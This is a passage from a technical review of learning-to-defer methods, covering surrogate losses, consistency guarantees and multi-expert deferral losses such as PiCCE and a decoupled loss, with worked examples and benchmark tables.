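where the maximum runs over the K labels. In the example with 100 labels, c = 0.10 and a wrong expert, the total weight falls from 11 to 1.1. If the network already ranks the true label first, that label gets all of it. If not, the true label gets 1 and the network's mistaken favourite gets 0.1. With an expert accuracy of 0.8, the factor that shrinks the differences between labels falls from 3.72 to 1.74, and it no longer grows with the number of labels.

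Liu and colleagues proved that the loss is consistent, even though it gives extra weight to the label the network currently scores highest, even when that label is wrong. The proof works because the expected loss is lowest when the extra weight falls on the most probable label. But the term with the maximum makes the loss non-convex in the scores, so training could in principle settle on scores that rank the wrong label highest.

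The same correction works with the one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax, and the consistency proof covers all three. On CIFAR-100, the researchers compared each corrected loss with its uncorrected version over five runs, using experts of different accuracy and several costs. They report that the corrected losses performed better and were more resistant to underfitting.

The single-stage loss needs no second round of training, but it includes the cost of asking an expert, c, so changing c means retraining the whole network. It suits systems where c is known and stable, while threshold correction is more practical when the operator expects to change c. Neither repair was designed for a separate form of underfitting that Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Experts Hurt*. They found that in systems with several experts, the classifier can underfit even when c is zero.

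## Guarantees for models of limited capacity, 2023 to 2026

The repaired losses of 2022 to 2024 remained consistent, but consistency guarantees the Bayes rule only if the system can choose its outputs freely at every input. A linear model cannot, because one set of weights produces all its scores, and raising a score for one patient also changes the scores of others. When no setting of the weights gives the best decision for every patient, the loss determines which errors the model makes, and consistency does not limit which errors those are.

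Models of limited capacity are common in deferral because training triples are expensive to collect and a small model needs fewer of them. Mozannar and colleagues add that linear models are easier to interpret, and that many practitioners now train only the last, linear layer of a large pretrained network.

### Missing a perfect pair

Realizable consistency is a guarantee for a limited family of models that contains a classifier and a deferral rule which together make no errors. A surrogate loss is realizable-consistent if minimising it within the family always yields such a pair.

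Mozannar and colleagues proved that the original softmax loss lacks this property, using an artificial problem with three labels and four groups of cases.

| Group | Share of cases | True label | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37.5% | 0 | Always right |
| B | 25% | 1 | Always wrong |
| C | 12.5% | 0 | Always wrong |
| D | 25% | 2 | Always wrong |

The model has four outputs, one for each of the three labels and ⊥ for deferral. Each output can have a nonzero score, s, on only one group. The perfect solution assigns ⊥ to group A, label 0 to group C, and labels 1 and 2 to B and D. The softmax loss penalises a poor fit even on deferred cases, so moving label 0 from C to A lowers the loss. With natural logarithms, the loss of the perfect solution is never below 1.22, while that of the altered solution can approach 0.69. The altered solution has to guess in group C and gets 8.3% of all cases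 wrong.

This proof does not use linear models, so the evidence that earlier losses miss a perfect linear pair comes from simulations. Mozannar and colleagues drew two random flat boundaries, one for the classifier and one for the deferral rule. The expert was always right on one side of the deferral boundary, and the labels on the other side followed the classifier's boundary exactly, so a perfect linear pair existed. On this data, the original softmax loss reached 89.1% accuracy and the one-vs-all loss 91.8%.

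### Why a perfect pair is hard to find

No known loss could make this search easy in every case, because of the hardness result in the first section. The proof uses an expert who always answers 0, so the system outputs 1 only if the deferral rule keeps the case and the classifier predicts 1. Finding a classifier and deferral rule that make no errors therefore means finding two flat boundaries that together enclose exactly the cases labelled 1. Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that it is hard to find even a solution slightly better than guessing for this problem.

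The problem is still hard when even the best pair makes a few errors. If the expert is always wrong, deferring never helps, so the task becomes finding one flat boundary when some labels are noisy, which is known to be hard. These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out methods that work on many real datasets.

Mozannar and colleagues also gave an exact method for linear models, a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For training case i, let t_i be 1 if the classifier is wrong and r_i be 1 if the system defers. The program minimises

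Σ_i ( φ_i + r_i · 1[m_i ≠ y_i] ), with φ_i ≥ t_i − r_i and φ_i ≥ 0.

The variable φ_i counts a classifier error only if the system keeps the case. The two inequalities give the same result as the product t_i(1 − r_i) but are linear, whereas the product would make the problem quadratic. Further constraints tie t_i and r_i to the two flat boundaries and require every training case to lie at least a small distance from each.

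For n cases with d features, the program has 2n binary variables, n + 2d continuous variables and 4n constraints. Mozannar and colleagues solved problems with 1,000 cases using commercial software, but they describe the method as limited to problems of moderate size. The main obstacle is the number of training cases, since the running time grows with it. The program also lets a user add constraints that hold exactly on the training data, such as a cap on the share of cases deferred or equal error rates for two groups.

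### A loss that accepts either answer

For larger problems and nonlinear models, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss called RealizableSurrogate:

L_RS = −2 log( p_y + 1[m = y] · p_⊥ ).

If the expert is wrong, the RealizableSurrogate loss depends only on p_y, the softmax output for the true label. If the expert is right, it depends on the sum of p_y and the deferral output p_⊥, so the network can fit the label or defer without being penalized for neglecting the other. Suppose the expert is right, p_⊥ is 0.98 and p_y is 0.01. With base-2 logarithms, the original softmax loss is 6.67, almost all of it for not fitting the label, while RealizableSurrogate is 0.03.

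The proof that it is realizable-consistent uses the fact that the loss is never lower than the system loss. When the expert is right and the system predicts a wrong label, that label is at least as probable as the true label and as deferral, so those two have a combined probability of at most 2/3. The loss is then at least −2 log₂(2/3), or about 1.17, which exceeds the system loss of 1 for an error. When the expert is wrong, the loss is twice the original softmax loss, which is also never lower than the system loss.

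The second step multiplies all the scores of a perfect pair by a growing number. The pair's decisions stay the same, but the probability of the chosen output approaches 1, so the loss approaches zero. Any minimiser must therefore have zero loss, and so make no errors. This argument holds only if the family contains every rescaled version of its members, as linear models and many neural networks do. In the four-group problem, the perfect solution's loss falls towards zero as s grows, while the altered solution's loss cannot fall below 0.5 because it guesses in group C.

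RealizableSurrogate is not convex in the scores. A convex loss that provably found perfect linear pairs would conflict with the hardness result, because an algorithm could minimise it efficiently. In the simulations where a perfect linear pair existed, gradient descent still reached zero training error.

A classifier that never has to fit deferred cases also learns less from them. Mozannar and colleagues therefore added ordinary cross-entropy on the labels, with a weight tuned on validation data. The mixed loss no longer has the guarantee. The table gives combined accuracy in percent for this tuned version and earlier methods. The CIFAR-10 expert knew five classes, and the ImageNet-16H photographs had the strongest distortion.

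| Data | Tuned RealizableSurrogate | Original softmax | One-vs-all | Comparing confidences | Confidence threshold | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, perfect pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 99.2 |
| Simulated, no perfect pair | 87.9 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
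| Hate speech | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| COMPAS | 67.0 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet-16H | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 60.4 |

Mozannar and colleagues say that all earlier approaches fail on the simulated problem, where a perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule exists, but the mixture loss from Madras and colleagues did best there. This result agrees with the theory, since the mixture loss is realizable-consistent, although it is not consistent. It did badly on several other tasks, so the guarantee alone does not make a loss useful. On real data, the new loss was competitive but not clearly better, and a plain confidence threshold matched or slightly beat it on hate speech and ImageNet-16H. For two of the four chest X-ray conditions, no method beat the human reader, and the system trained with the new loss deferred to the reader.

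The exact program did best when data were scarce and a linear model was suitable. In a simulation with 1,000 training cases and no perfect pair, the lowest achievable error was 7.5%. The program reached 11.2%, RealizableSurrogate 17.8% and the original softmax loss 21.4%. The program minimises training error exactly, so the 3.7-point gap between its error and the lowest achievable error comes from fitting a limited sample.

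### Combining the two guarantees

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that RealizableSurrogate is consistent, and they left open whether any loss could have both guarantees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong took up both questions in 2024 in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. Let C be the cost of deferring on a particular case, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They rewrote the system loss on that case as

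C · 1[output is not y] + (1 − C) · 1[output is neither y nor ⊥].

Predicting the true label costs 0, deferring costs C, and predicting a wrong label costs C + (1 − C) = 1, as before. Replacing the two counts with smooth functions gives a family of losses:

C · Ψ(p_y) + (1 − C) · Ψ(p_y + p_⊥),

where Ψ is a function that falls to zero as its argument approaches 1. All the versions they studied are realizable-consistent, by much the same argument as before.

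With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the loss is also consistent for every cost in this range. Its expected value at an input is 1 minus a weighted average, in which p_k weights the probability of label k and p_⊥ weights 1 minus the average cost of deferring. The expected loss is lowest when all the weight is on the largest of these quantities, which matches the Bayes rule. This shows that a loss with both guarantees exists.

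The answer for RealizableSurrogate itself is less certain. Apart from the factor of 2, it corresponds to Ψ(t) = −log t, with C equal to 1 when the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. Mao and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that this version is consistent for that cost, but a small example contradicts the claim. Suppose the class probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the expert always answers label 1. The loss depends on p_1 and p_⊥ only through their sum. It is lowest when that sum is 0.40 and the other two outputs are 0.35 and 0.25, regardless of how the 0.40 is split between p_1 and p_⊥. If both are 0.20, the system predicts label 2 and is wrong 65% of the time, while predicting label 1 or deferring would be wrong only 60% of the time.

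Even a unique minimiser can give the wrong deferral decision if the expert's answers vary. With class probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and an expert who is right 63% of the time whichever label is true, the loss is lowest when p_1 is about 0.43 and p_⊥ is about 0.35, so the system keeps the case although the expert is more accurate. Similar examples exist for the intermediate choices Ψ(t) = (1 − t^q)/q with q between 0 and 1, for which the paper makes the same claim. These examples do not affect the version with Ψ(t) = 1 − t.

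Realizable consistency is also less informative when the loss includes a fee for every consultation. A system can then reach zero loss only by never deferring, so the guarantee covers only problems that the classifier can solve alone.

### Bounds within a model family

Both guarantees describe a loss at its minimum. An H-consistency bound also covers models that have not reached it, where H stands for the family of models. For Ψ(t) = 1 − t and K labels, the bound is

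D(f) − D* + G_D ≤ (K + 1) · ( S(f) − S* + G_S ).

D(f) is the system loss of a model f in the family, and D* is the lowest system loss in the family. S(f) and S* are the corresponding values of the surrogate. The minimizability gaps, G_D and G_S, are each the difference between the lowest loss a single model in the family can achieve and the average loss from picking the best model separately for each input.

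The bound follows from the weighted average above. The system chooses the largest of K + 1 outputs, which has probability at least 1/(K + 1). If the chosen action is 0.10 worse than the best one at some input, the surrogate there is at least 0.10/(K + 1) above its minimum. With 10 labels, a right-hand bracket of 0.005 limits the left-hand side to 0.055. With 100 labels, the limit is 0.505, which is too large to be very useful.

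The theorem covers families in which each output can take any value at a given input, independently of the other outputs, including linear models and common neural networks. Choosing the best model in such a family separately for each input reproduces the Bayes rule, so D* − G_D is the loss of the Bayes rule. Likewise, S* − G_S is the lowest surrogate loss that any function can achieve. The bound therefore limits how much a model's loss can exceed the Bayes rule's, given how much its surrogate loss exceeds that minimum. If a linear family cannot bring the surrogate loss within 0.03 of the minimum on a problem with 10 labels, the bound is at least 0.33 for every model in the family.

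In ordinary classification, the surrogate's gap is zero when a model is perfect, so an H-consistency bound implies realizable consistency. In deferral, the gap can remain even when a model is perfect. In the four-group problem, the original softmax loss could fall to 0.52 if scores could be chosen freely at each input, but no model in the family reaches that value, even though one makes no errors. The original softmax loss therefore has an H-consistency bound but is not realizable-consistent. The mixture loss has no such bound, although it is realizable-consistent.

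The 2024 experiments showed little practical difference between the losses. On hate speech, COMPAS and CIFAR-10H, the best and worst of six losses were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points apart. On COMPAS, the standard deviation between runs of a single loss was as high as 2.3 points. The benefit of realizable consistency is still clearest in simulations built to contain a perfect pair.

### Several experts

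Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the family to systems that choose among J experts. Counting only errors, suppose that k of the experts are right on a case. The loss is

(1 − k) · Ψ(p_y) + Σ_j Ψ(p_y + p_j),

where the sum covers the experts who are right and p_j is the output for expert j. With Ψ(t) = 1 − t, this reduces to 1 minus the total probability given to the true label and to the experts who are right. Any correct way of handling the case counts equally.

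The logarithm no longer works because, when two experts are right, Ψ(p_y) has a weight of −1 and the loss falls without limit as p_y approaches zero. The theorem on realizable consistency excludes the logarithm by requiring Ψ to approach 1 as its argument approaches zero. For Ψ(t) = 1 − t, the H-consistency bound has the factor K + J instead of K + 1.

Mao and colleagues proved both guarantees for choosing between a fixed classifier and one expert. With more than two options in total, the guarantees for error-based costs assume that at most one option is right on any case, which the joint-training theorem does not require. Two competent radiologists would usually violate this assumption, since both are right on easy X-rays.

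In a simulation with two experts, where a linear model could solve the task perfectly, models trained with the new joint loss came close to 100% accuracy, while those trained with the older losses did not. On four image datasets, the new loss gave an average accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points above the better of two earlier losses. Mao and colleagues claim only that the new loss matches the earlier ones on such data. These results do not settle whether it trains well as the number of experts grows.

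The 2025 paper also strengthened some of the weaker bounds, which allow the excess system loss to be as large as the square root of the excess surrogate loss. Under such a bound, bringing the surrogate loss within 0.0001 of its minimum guarantees only that the system loss is within about 0.01 of its own minimum. The two excess losses become closer to proportional if the best action nearly always beats the next best by a clear margin and the family of models contains the Bayes rule.

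### Reaching the minimum

None of these bounds shows that gradient descent will bring the surrogate near its minimum. The loss with the cleanest theory, which uses Ψ(t) = 1 − t, is hard to train. When the expert is wrong and p_y is 0.01, cross-entropy pushes the true label's score up with a gradient of 0.99, while Ψ(t) = 1 − t gives a gradient of about 0.01. A network that starts out confidently wrong therefore receives almost no correction under this loss. Mozannar and colleagues listed conditions for provably minimising losses like RealizableSurrogate as an open problem.

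Like consistency, the bounds do not account for error from limited data. Mozannar and colleagues derived a guarantee for the exact program on new data, but with 1,000 cases, 30 features and weights of up to 1, its error limit is above 100%.

The October 2026 paper on adaptive inference by Liu, Regol and colleagues cites the guarantees of 2023 to 2025 as established theory for fixed experts. Its own theorems cover systems that learn every classifier, but only for minimisation over all functions, and they do not include realizable consistency. The first section gave the bound for a router that picks one of T classifiers directly. A cascade tries the classifiers in order and decides after each whether to continue, and the factor in its bound is 2^(T−1)(K − 1). With five classifiers (T = 5) and 10 labels (K = 10), the factor is 144, compared with 45 for direct routing. Liu and colleagues proved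 that no smaller factor works in general. The worst cases have deferral probabilities of exactly 0.5 at every stage. If every probability is at least 0.4 away from 0.5, the factor in this example falls to about 14.

Liu and colleagues concede that their hinge loss, a piecewise linear surrogate, can be harder to optimise than a logarithmic one. In their simulations, the classifiers learned quickly, but the router needed far more labelled data. After training on 1,000 labelled cases, the router often failed to choose the best of the trained classifiers. They then used another 1,000 labelled cases and 20,000 unlabelled ones to correct its choices, which fixed routing errors on 10.65% of inputs and introduced new ones on 1.45%.

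## Choosing among several experts, 2021 to 2026

A hospital with several radiologists has to decide who should read each X-ray that its software hands over. Researchers extended the single-expert losses to this problem in 2022, but systems trained with the new losses sometimes became less accurate when capable experts were added. Two groups proposed different fixes in 2026, and the second group argued that the first fix had created a new problem.

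### The best rule for J experts

Let m_j be the answer of expert j, Acc_j(x) that expert's accuracy at x, and c_j the fee for asking. If expert j answers, the expected loss is 1 − Acc_j(x) + c_j. The argument for one expert also applies here. The best rule is to find the expert with the highest Acc_j(x) − c_j and defer to that person if this value is at least max η_y(x). Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) derived the version without fees in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. The rest of this section uses that version unless it mentions a fee.

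Suppose the most probable label has a probability of 0.60, and three radiologists have accuracies of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 on this kind of image. If their fees are 0, 0.05 and 0.15, subtracting each fee from the radiologist's accuracy leaves 0.70, 0.75 and 0.70. The system should ask the second radiologist, although the third is more accurate.

A pool of experts is most useful when its members have different strengths. If one radiologist is right on 95% of fractures and 75% of lung infections, and another has those rates reversed, each is right 85% of the time on an even mix of the two. A system that can tell the two kinds of image apart can reach 95% by sending each image to the stronger radiologist.

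The rule uses each expert's accuracy separately. Since only one person answers, it does not matter whether two experts tend to make the same mistakes. Adding an expert also cannot lower the accuracy of the best possible system, which can ignore that person. With the training losses below, shared mistakes can matter and adding an expert can lower accuracy.

### From mixtures to consistent losses

Keswani and colleagues proposed an early method in 2021. As Verma and colleagues describe it, the system could pass a case to any combination of the classifier and the experts, so it had a different problem to solve from choosing one of them. Hemmer and colleagues took up the single choice in 2022. Their system gives the classifier a weight w_0(x) and each expert a weight w_j(x), with all the weights adding up to 1. The training loss is

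− log( w_0(x)·p_y + Σ_j 1[m_j = y]·w_j(x) ),

where p_y is the classifier's probability for the true label. After training, whoever has the largest weight answers.

Verma and colleagues proved that this method is not consistent. One expert is enough for a counterexample. Suppose three labels are equally likely and the expert is right 60% of the time, whichever label is true. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives each label a probability of one third and the weights are 0.6 for the classifier and 0.4 for the expert. Because the classifier has the larger weight, the system keeps the case and is wrong 67% of the time, while the expert would be wrong 40% of the time. With a single expert, the method's loss is the RealizableSurrogate loss without its factor of 2, but the decision rule is different. RealizableSurrogate compares the expert's 0.4 with the classifier's weight on its best label,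 which is only 0.2, so it would defer.

Verma and colleagues replaced the mixture with two losses that they proved consistent. Both give the network K + J outputs, one for each label and one for each expert, and both need every expert's answer on every training case. The softmax version is

− log p_y − Σ_j 1[m_j = y]·log p_⊥j,

where p_⊥j is the output for deferring to expert j. It adds one term for every expert who is right. With A(x) as the sum of all the expert accuracies at x, the outputs at the minimum are

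p_y = η_y(x) / (1 + A(x)) and p_⊥j = Acc_j(x) / (1 + A(x)).

As with one expert, the best action is the one with the highest output. Dividing p_⊥j by 1 minus the sum of all the expert outputs gives expert j's accuracy.

As with one expert, this conversion can give values above 1. With several experts, an error in one expert's output also distorts the estimates for the others. For two experts with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5, the correct outputs are 0.348 and 0.217. If the network instead outputs 0.448 for the first expert and lowers the label outputs by a total of 0.1, the first expert's estimated accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1.34. The second's rises from 0.5 to 0.65, even though its own output has not changed.

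The one-vs-all version uses a separate yes-or-no question for each expert, so an error in one score does not affect the conversion of another. Verma and colleagues compared it with the softmax version on CIFAR-10, using four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed. As they made the other three more accurate, the softmax system's calibration error for the guesser rose almost in step, while the one-vs-all system's estimate stayed accurate. In another test, they added copies of an expert who was right 70% of the time on five classes and guessed on the rest. With pools of 4 to 20 experts, the calibration error was about 2% for the one-vs-all loss and 4.5% for the softmax loss. The one-vs-all system was also more accurate overall with 12 or fewer experts, but the softmax system did better with 20.

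They then trained systems to classify skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech with 2 to 10 simulated experts, adding a better expert each time. The one-vs-all system never did worse than a classifier working alone. The softmax system and Hemmer and colleagues' mixture sometimes did worse on skin lesions and galaxies, even though they used the same classifier design and also had help from experts.

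Mao, Mohri and Zhong later showed that the two consistent losses belong to a general family, which extends Charusaie and colleagues' single-expert method by adding a term for each expert who is right. They also derived H-consistency bounds for part of this family.

### Why more experts can hurt

In their February 2026 paper on systems with several experts, Liu and colleagues traced the loss of accuracy to the sum A(x). In the earlier example, with class probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and one expert who is right 80% of the time, the softmax outputs for the two most probable labels were 0.333 and 0.167, a gap of 0.167. With eight such experts, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, so the outputs fall to 0.081 and 0.041 and the gap to about 0.04. They argue that a narrower gap makes the right label harder to identify from limited data, so the classifier underfits.

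Extra experts cause underfitting in a different way than a cost does. A cost moves the ratio between the labels' probabilities closer to one, but extra experts divide every label's output by the same number, so in the example the first label stays exactly twice as probable as the second. The smaller gap may therefore be only part of the explanation.

In April 2026, Montreuil and colleagues described another part, which concerns how the loss distributes its training signal. If six of eight experts are right on a case, the softmax loss has seven terms for that case instead of one. Cases that many experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the close decisions between predicting and deferring. In theory, the loss surface can also become much more curved, which makes gradient descent less stable. In trained linear models, however, the largest curvature rose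 only from 0.82 with one expert to 1.12 with 32, far below the theoretical limit of 16.5.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, of which 120 are dog breeds. Each simulated expert specialised in five breeds, with no overlap between experts, and identified those breeds correctly 85% or 88% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The experts were right on 75% of other dogs and guessed on everything else. If the higher figure is right and the system always chose the best expert for each dog, increasing the pool from 4 to 20 experts would lower the overall error by about one percentage point.

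As the pool of experts grew, the error of the softmax system rose from 42.7% to 48.0%, and that of the one-vs-all system rose from 45.8% to 66.6%. The classifiers themselves also became less accurate.

The division by 1 + A(x) cannot explain the one-vs-all result, because at the minimum of the one-vs-all loss, the output for each label equals its class probability, however many experts there are. The cause may be the network layers that all the outputs share. Each expert adds a term to the loss, and the gradients from those terms can pull the shared layers away from features needed to predict the labels. The result also shows that Verma and colleagues' encouraging tests, which used at most ten experts and a few labels, provide little evidence about tasks with many labels.

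### Rewarding one correct expert

If the best expert for each case were known, the system could train on that expert's answers alone and the sum would never build up. Liu and colleagues first considered using the expert whom the network currently scores highest, but this makes the loss discontinuous. If two experts have almost equal scores and only one is right, the term for the expert suddenly appears or disappears when their order changes, and gradient descent cannot handle such jumps.

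Their solution, PiCCE (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), chooses the highest-scoring expert among those who were right on the training case. With softmax outputs, its loss is

− log p_y − log( max p_⊥j over the experts with m_j = y ),

and the second term is zero if nobody was right. When two correct experts change places, their outputs are equal at that moment, so the loss does not jump.

The denominator at the minimum is now 1 + V(x), where V(x) is the probability that at least one expert is right, so the denominator can never exceed 2. With eight independent experts, each right with probability 0.8, V(x) is almost exactly 1 and the gap between the two top labels is 0.15. If all eight always give the same answer, V(x) is 0.8 and the gap is 0.167, the same as with one expert.

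The table gives the error of the whole system in percent, averaged over three runs. MiceBone contains microscope images of collagen fibres in bone, classified by eight professional annotators. Chaoyang contains images of colon tissue labelled by two pathologists, and Liu and colleagues added simulated experts for the larger pools. Each CIFAR-100 expert specialised in two animal classes.

| Task | Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
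|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 18.48 | 18.32 | 19.46 | 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 21.13 | 18.11 | 22.91 | 18.63 |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.32 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.35 | 2.04 | 2.48 | 1.02 |

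With PiCCE, a larger pool of experts usually helped or made little difference, except on Chaoyang, where the softmax version's error still rose from 1.22% to 2.04%. On ImageNet, the softmax version gained 0.8 points from the additional experts, close to the one point available. MiceBone is the best evidence for real use because all eight experts were people. With all eight, the softmax version of PiCCE classified 61% of the images itself, compared with 44% for the original loss.

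PiCCE always ranks the labels correctly at its minimum, but Liu and colleagues proved that it chooses the right expert only if one expert is the most accurate on input x. Adding that expert to any group of the others must also do more than adding anyone else would to raise the chance that someone in the group is right.

Experts with complementary strengths can violate this condition if the system cannot tell from the input whose strength applies. Suppose that among 100 cases that look alike, expert B is right on 55 and expert C is right on the other 45. Expert A is right on 60, 30 from each group. A is the best choice, but either B or C is right on every case, and the PiCCE loss is lowest when B has the highest expert score. If the most probable label has a probability of 0.50, the system defers to B and makes 45 errors instead of 40. Liu and colleagues note that their condition is sufficient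 but not necessary, so PiCCE can still choose correctly in some pools that violate it.

### Correct experts pushed down

Montreuil and colleagues objected that PiCCE penalises correct experts. The softmax outputs must add up to 1, and on each case the loss rewards only the true label and one correct expert, so gradient descent lowers the scores of all the other correct experts, just as it lowers the scores of wrong labels. If two correct experts have outputs of 0.30 and 0.25, the gradient is 2 × 0.30 − 1 = −0.40 for the first and 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 for the second. Since training moves against the gradient, the first score rises and the second falls. The loss is then more likely to reward the first expert again the next time both are right, so a small early advantage can become permanent.

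A test built around this problem had two experts, a generalist and a specialist. On 15% of cases, the specialist was right 75% of the time, while the generalist and the best possible classifier were each right 60% of the time. The generalist was also right on 73% of the cases in this group that the specialist got right. On all other cases, the classifier was right 90% of the time and neither expert was worth asking.

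PiCCE never chose the specialist in five runs, and its overall accuracy was 84.3%. Montreuil and colleagues' method chose the specialist in 99% of the cases where it should have, and its overall accuracy was 87.5%. The one-vs-all loss and the asymmetric softmax also reached 87.5%, so the test shows a weakness of PiCCE more than a unique strength of their method.

This failure is compatible with the consistency proof. With two experts, the condition requires only that one be the best, and here the specialist is. The loss on the rare group is lowest, at about 2.10 per case, when the specialist ranks first. But it also has a local minimum, at about 2.36, when the generalist ranks first, and small steps from there do not lower it. The generalist is right more often on the other 85% of cases, which probably puts it first for all cases early in training.

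Even when its loss is at its lowest point, PiCCE gives the accuracy of only the best expert. In this example, the generalist's output converts to an accuracy of 0.05 instead of the true 0.60, because it counts only the cases that the specialist gets wrong. A hospital could not use these outputs to choose a replacement when its first choice was busy.

### Separate outputs for labels and experts

Montreuil and colleagues attribute all these faults to putting labels and experts in one list of competing actions. Their decoupled loss gives the labels a softmax of their own, p, and each expert a separate sigmoid output, u_j = 1/(1 + exp(−s_j)), where s_j is the score for expert j:

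− log p_y − (λ/J)·Σ_j [ 1[m_j = y]·log u_j + 1[m_j ≠ y]·log(1 − u_j) ].

The constant λ sets the total weight on the experts. For any positive λ, the loss is lowest when p equals the class probabilities and each u_j equals expert j's accuracy. The system then applies the Bayes rule directly, deferring to the expert with the largest u_j if that score exceeds the largest p_k. The gradient for expert j is (λ/J)(u_j − 1) when the expert is right, so a correct answer raises the expert's score whatever the others answered.

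With one expert and λ = 1, this is the same combination of cross-entropy and a one-vs-all term that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction in 2022. The new work extends it to many experts and explains why the separation helps training.

Montreuil and colleagues proved that the system loss exceeds its minimum by at most

max( 2√2, √(2J/λ) ) · √(excess of the decoupled loss over its own minimum).

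If the weight per expert, λ/J, is at least 1/4, the factor is 2√2 (about 2.83) regardless of the number of experts, J. For the original softmax loss, the factor is √(2(J + 1)), which is about 4.2 for eight experts and 8.1 for 32.

The guarantee still depends on the number of experts, despite its constant factor, because the excess under the square root is a sum over experts. Suppose λ/J is 1/2, the label term is at its minimum and each expert's term is 0.01 above its minimum. With eight experts, the total excess is 0.04 and the bound is 0.57. With 32, the excess is 0.16 and the bound is 1.13, which is too large to guarantee anything. Comparing the factors alone can also mislead. The loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed in 2025 has a larger factor, K + J, but no square root, so its guarantee improves faster as training approaches the minimum.

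Because of the separation, the experts' answers have no direct effect on the label scores, so the loss fits the classifier to every case, including those it will defer. A small classifier therefore cannot give up accuracy on cases that experts handle to do better on the rest, which was the main benefit of joint training in the two-group example. Montreuil and colleagues do not list this drawback among their limitations. The bound does not reflect it because the bound measures the excess over the best that any functions could achieve.

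### Tests of the decoupled loss

Montreuil and colleagues compared their loss with five others on CIFAR-10, using pools of similar experts. The best expert was right 70% of the time, and each further expert was one percentage point less accurate. Whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were too, so the extra experts contributed nothing. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. The classifier columns show how accurate the system's classifier would be if it answered every case.

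| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Ordinary classifier, no deferral | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| PiCCE with softmax | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Original softmax | 81.5 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
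| Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The results independently confirm that the original softmax and one-vs-all losses get worse as the pool of experts grows. With the original softmax, the classifier lost only three points, but the system lost ten because it deferred far too often. With 32 experts, it sent 70% of the images to people who were less accurate than its classifier. PiCCE held steady, as Liu and colleagues had claimed, but it deferred more than a third of the images and did worse than an ordinary classifier.

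Classifier accuracy fell most steeply with the asymmetric softmax. This loss estimates the right probabilities at its minimum, but its formula for expert accuracy contains the label scores, so errors about the experts also change the labels' gradients. The 2025 loss deferred every image and learned almost nothing about the labels. Mao and colleagues had found it slightly better than earlier losses on four image datasets, so its performance seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

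These figures probably favour the decoupled loss somewhat. Montreuil and colleagues measured them on the same validation images they used to choose the best version of each model and to set the expert weight for their own method.

The differences were much smaller with human answers from CIFAR-10H. The researchers trained only the final layer of the network. With pools of 5, 10 and 20 annotators, the decoupled system reached 96.0%, 95.8% and 96.1%, while PiCCE reached 95.4%, 95.7% and 95.3%. The standard deviations between draws of annotators were 0.2 to 0.5 points, so these leads are weak evidence that the decoupled system is better. Most of the answers were also smoothed estimates, because annotators needed to have labelled only 200 of the 10,000 images to qualify and the researchers filled in the rest.

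In the last test, the task was to identify types of forest from map data, and five trained models served as the experts. The decoupled system was right 93.4% of the time, an ordinary classifier 92.9% and PiCCE 90.8%. However, the decoupled system's own classifier would have reached 94.1% by answering every case, so deferring lowered the system's accuracy by 0.7 points. The expert outputs may still have improved the shared layers during training.

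Liu and colleagues compared their method, PiCCE, only with the losses it was meant to fix, and their experiments came before the decoupled loss. Montreuil and colleagues tested their decoupled loss against PiCCE, but not on the ImageNet dogs or MiceBone, where PiCCE had done well. For a large pool, the evidence favours the decoupled loss when the experts overlap heavily or when the operator needs an accuracy estimate for each expert. PiCCE has the better record when every expert has labelled every example, as all eight annotators had in MiceBone.

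### Asking several experts or giving one more information

*Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2026), by Montreuil and colleagues, extends deferral to the top k experts, for decisions that justify more than one opinion. How much this helps depends on how often the experts make the same mistakes, which doesn't matter when choosing a single expert. With two possible labels and three experts who are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they always agree. After subtracting a fee of 0.05 per expert from accuracy, even the independent vote scores slightly lower than a single expert, 0.746 against 0.75.

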